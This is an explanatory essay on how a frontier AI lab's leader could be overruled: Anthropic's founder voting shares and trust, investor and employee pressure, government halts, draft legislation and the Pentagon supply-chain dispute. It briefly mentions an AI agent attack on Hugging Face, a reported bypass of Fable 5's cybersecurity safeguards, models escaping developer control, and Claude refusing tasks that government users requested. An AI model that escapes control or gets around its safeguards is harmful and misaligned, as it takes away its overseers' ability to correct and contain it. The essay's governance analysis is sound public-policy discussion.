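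Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, says the arrangement also makes it harder for outsiders to force through an unwanted merger or remove directors by a shareholder vote. That is a benefit if investors want Anthropic to take more risks with safety. But it doesn't protect the company from the founders themselves, and Anthropic warned investors in the same document that the founders' interests might differ from theirs.

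The founders' share also weakens a possible alliance against them. Without it, public investors could have elected the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If trustees and investors had both lost confidence in Amodei, they could have removed him from his job and from the board. They now need the support of four founders to do both.

During the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Israel may have meant only that Anthropic's directors, who have duties to shareholders, would not act as recklessly as OpenAI's. But if he meant that nobody could suddenly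 dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, his answer should worry anyone relying on the trust to restrain the chief executive.

Those duties to shareholders also give Anthropic's directors a weaker mandate on safety than OpenAI's directors, who must put the mission alone first on safety questions. Anthropic's directors must weigh the mission against other interests, including shareholders' money. They can lawfully put safety first, but an investor who thought they had ignored the cost could sue them. At a listed public benefit corporation, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over this balance, or about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offer price.

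The trust's power over the board has also given the founders an unexpected advantage. Because the trust can elect most of the directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. She cannot choose the directors the trust elects, but she has a formal role in governing a board that is supposed to supervise her and her brother.

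### Who could force the trust to back down?

A dismissal would put a lot of employees' money at risk. If Anthropic's value fell by 30% from $2 trillion, shareholders would lose $600 billion. Anthropic's employees, who numbered about 5,300 at the end of September, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Many employees will therefore hold shares they cannot sell until about May 2027. After that they can sell shares to spread their risk, which should make them somewhat less desperate to reverse a dismissal.

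The trustees would lose nothing, and public shareholders could not vote out the directors the trustees had elected. The trust could therefore resist pressure longer than a board that shareholders elect, unless someone used an override against it.

Cloud companies have less direct power than employees. Google and Amazon each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but their shares carry no votes. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic buys computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so no single supplier has the leverage over it that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

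Anthropic's contracts still create pressure. It has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether it uses it or not. It would still owe this money if a dismissal drove customers away. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a fall in sales could cost Anthropic an investment just when it needed the money. But a shortage of money is unlikely to force the directors to reverse themselves within five days. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected another $79.4 billion from the listing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Only $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within a year.

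The founders could do more harm by leaving Anthropic together, as they left OpenAI. Each has between 241 million and 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the remaining fifth would still let them leave without worrying about a salary. They cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing, but they can still resign. Investors would probably compete to fund their next company, and researchers could follow them there.

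Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also offer the founders jobs and computing power, much as Microsoft did for Altman. Doing so would damage their investments in Anthropic, but Microsoft took the same risk with its stake in OpenAI in 2023. Each company would also have reason to fear that another would make an offer first.

The trust would have a much better chance of removing Amodei if it secured the support of some of his co-founders before its directors voted. If four of them supported his dismissal, he could not use the Class F share to fight it, and they could also vote him off the board. One of them could replace him, giving employees a leader they already knew. OpenAI's directors had one co-founder on their side, Sutskever, and lost his support within three days. Anthropic's trustees would need four who would keep supporting the dismissal despite pressure from colleagues and friends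 and a fall in the value of their own shares.

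## Can a government overrule a lab leader?

In May 2023, six months before his board dismissed him, Altman asked the US government to become a check on OpenAI. He told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke licences. Licensing requires a company to persuade the agency before it acts, while most other rules leave the government to object afterwards.

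In June 2025 Amodei called for a federal standard that would make companies publish how they test their models and limit the risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted "more serious and binding regulation", Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

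In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Tom's Hardware) quotes the company as wanting policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

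These were requests for laws that did not exist. Congress had still not passed a federal AI law in mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. A lab leader's reaction is more informative when a government stops him, or when someone writes down the terms on which it could do so.

### What existing laws can stop

The European Commission has the clearest written power to take a model off the market. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to demand that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can reverse a decision to release a model in Europe, but it has much less power over what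 a company in California trains or uses internally. A company that disliked its demands could also leave the European market.

American states have mostly relied on disclosure and penalties. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, and those that don't can be fined, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York also requires plans for preventing a catastrophe. Illinois went further by requiring an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. But none of these laws requires a company to get the state's permission before releasing a model, and an auditor who checks a company against its own policy has little to object to if the policy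 is weak.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An outside auditor, like Amodei's embedded evaluators, could warn the directors but would leave any action to them. The programme set up by an earlier executive order was also voluntary. It was led by the National Security Agency and was meant to test models before release for their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI.

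State attorneys general can ask the courts for more. In late September Florida's James Uthmeier asked a judge to bar OpenAI, while his lawsuit against it continued, from developing any model without an independent third party's approval. Tom's Hardware doubted that a Florida order could reach beyond the state, because the law he relied on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". Rob Bonta of California, who had negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleged that the company had created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

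A judge who agreed with these states could stop a lab leader, but the states first have to find out what happened. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one. If Bonta is right, a state with subpoena powers has had the same trouble getting information as OpenAI's 2023 board, which depended on the chief executive for most of what it knew.

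### The order of 12 June

The US government halted two models in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that night because, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

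The order overruled Amodei, and his staff could not have reversed it the way OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's firing in 2023. They could have threatened to join a competitor, but the Commerce Department could have sent that competitor the same letter.

However, the government did not have to explain its reasons first. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic thought the problem was narrow. The Washington Post reported that members of Congress from both parties wrote to ask what analysis officials had done and whether Anthropic's models were different from other companies'.

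The department lifted the order on 30 June, a few days after it let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "future models", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The 18-day halt therefore gave officials some influence over models Anthropic had not yet built.

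OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request rather than under an order, and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Altman accepted the testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The distinction is fair, because officials who decide whether a model is safe enough to release are checking a company, while officials who choose its customers are partly running it. But if a model is safe only when careful people use it, somebody has to decide who those people are, and Altman would leave that decision to OpenAI.

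Export controls are also a clumsy way to stop a dangerous model. They are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so an order like the one in June would not by itself prevent American employees from training a model or using it inside the company. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Four months later it showed Congress the kind of process it wanted.

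### Anthropic's terms for a halt

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers, and the company confirmed it. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises Politico's report. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes the court procedure in more detail. A halt would work like this:

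1. An independent evaluator, whom the AI company may pay, finds an imminent risk and reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. The Commerce Secretary personally approves a detailed case for stopping the model.
3. The department takes the case to the federal District Court in Washington, DC. No other court can hear it.
4. The department has to show an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also explain how and when this could happen, and prove that no milder measure would work.
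5. The judge decides the case from scratch, without deferring to the department's view.
6. The order expires after 45 days. To renew it, the department has to prove the whole case again.

To hold a model back for a year, the department would have to win nine times. Each time, a lab leader's lawyers would need to defeat only one part of the case. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would meet the draft's wording, "present or impending". Companies could also choose their evaluators. Bullock criticised the lack of government licensing for these evaluators and thought they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

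The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would remove most of what California, New York and Illinois have passed. It is less certain whether states would lose the power to halt a model. A clause lists this among the powers they would lose, including when they act through a court. Wiblin points out that the clause is not connected to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power under the current wording. He suspects this is a drafting mistake and thinks Anthropic meant to take the power away.

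In June Anthropic had said states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, argued that the October draft did not meet this standard because it was weaker than Anthropic's June proposals and, in places, than existing state laws. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects Bores's and other early reactions. Nathan Calvin, another critic, thought the bill could make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

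#### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a post quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the company wanted a court to be able to act fast in an emergency, but that a power to halt models needed protection against abuse. He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the draft bill would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it.

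Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state powers. States would help set standards for evaluators and help regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. Wiblin objected that this still would not let a state order the shutdown. He reported that Amodei had called the affair one of the things Anthropic could have handled better and had attributed it to communication.

Cimino compared the procedure to emergency rules on workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thought this comparison worked against Cimino, because under the workplace rules officials can get a temporary order from a judge without first warning the employer. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, since some AI accidents may be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the draft's damage thresholds.

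Bullock was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. He thought that even someone who took safety seriously might want weaker shutdown powers if they did not trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had good reason for such distrust after the June order.

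But the draft may not protect Anthropic from the power it has most reason to fear. According to Business Today, it would forbid any other federal agency from halting a model on its own, and would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge. Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the department could repeat the June order without a judge's approval. A hostile administration could use those powers to avoid the draft's process, under which officials with an honest safety concern would have to prove their case every 45 days.

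Amodei has asked for the government to be able to stop him, but his company has tried to limit that power at least twice. Earlier in the year, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. This account comes second-hand from unnamed sources, who also said that Anthropic had pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks. Both positions fit Anthropic's October draft bill, which is stronger on information than on enforcement.

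Congress may not accept Anthropic's terms. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring found interest in both parties in measures as strong as a mandatory kill switch, but thought divided government made the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump would normally have to sign any bill, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

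### The Pentagon's demand

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to remove a lab leader's safeguards. It began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, but that September it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it offered to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Amodei refused to give up those two, even though the company had a $200 million contract and was the first leading AI developer to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

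On 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, finding a "significant supply chain risk" that no milder measure could address. His department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

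Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended both the designation under one statute and an order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 27 August she set that designation aside. The statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that this did not describe a company enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. She also ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

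Anthropic lost under the other statute, which has a broader definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the case depended on a few words about the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought its motives were irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

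On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing by the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

#### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon has a serious argument. Soldiers need to know that their equipment will work, and Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing things that government users asked for. The Pentagon and Anthropic had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, welcomed a ruling under which "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds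 Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Amodei says that nobody elected him, and it would be odd to worry about his unaccountable power and then give him a veto over an elected government's lawful decisions.

But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought a different model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted that Judge Lin left it free to do that. Designating Anthropic a security risk also cut the company off from contractors' defence work. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company open about its restrictions. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argues that the label was retaliation for what it had said about AI safety. The majority disagreed,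 finding that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The Pentagon punished Amodei but did not overrule him. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove its restrictions, and the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government. The company could also afford to lose the work. Less than two months after the ruling, it held its record stock-market listing. The June order was much harder to defy because it affected all of Anthropic's customers for the two models at once.

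### Could the government become the greater danger?

Wiblin wants a much stronger brake than Anthropic proposed, but he thinks the most dangerous arrangement would be to put AI companies under the people who already control the US military and intelligence agencies. A president who controlled AGI would also have an army, and no board or trust could remove him.

A power to halt models is safer than a power to command them, since officials who can only forbid a release cannot direct what the model does. In practice, though, a power to halt can become a power to command, because a company that is losing money every day will promise a lot to get its product back. Anthropic's promises in June were about security and look reasonable, but a less scrupulous official could ask for political favours. Wiblin expects hostile members of the Trump administration would use any discretion this way while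 doing nothing about dangerous research.

Courts and legislatures can restrain the executive, but in 2026 they did so only in part. Judge Lin protected Anthropic from the broadest measures, which shows that a company can defeat the government in court. But her final ruling came six months after Hegseth and Trump announced the ban, and the appeals court accepted the narrower measure. No court decided whether the June order was lawful before the department lifted it. The few members of Congress who questioned that order by letter could ask for an explanation but could not cancel it.

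The courts were also applying laws that Congress had written for other purposes. The appeals court's decision depended on how broadly it read the word "manipulate" in a statute about securing government technology. Tech Policy Press published an argument that Congress, not the president, must settle questions as large as how to govern the most capable AI. A dedicated law could require evidence, set time limits and limit what officials may demand in return for lifting an order. Even someone who fears the government more than the labs has reason to prefer such a law to orders issued without one.

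Such a law would still have to settle whether a court rules before or after a model is stopped. If the department must win in court first, as in Anthropic's draft, a lab leader can go on using a dangerous system until the case is decided. If the model stops first, as Mowshowitz wants, an official acting in bad faith can do great damage before a judge hears the case. A short emergency halt, followed within days by a hearing at which the government has to prove its case, would limit both dangers. If the government was wrong, the company would lose some revenue but could switch the model back on.

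Judges can act only if the government brings a case, and under Anthropic's draft only the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could bring one. Trump showed he would side with a chief executive when he pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases in the same court. A lab leader friendly with the president would then also have to worry about officials in California or Florida, whom the president cannot dismiss.
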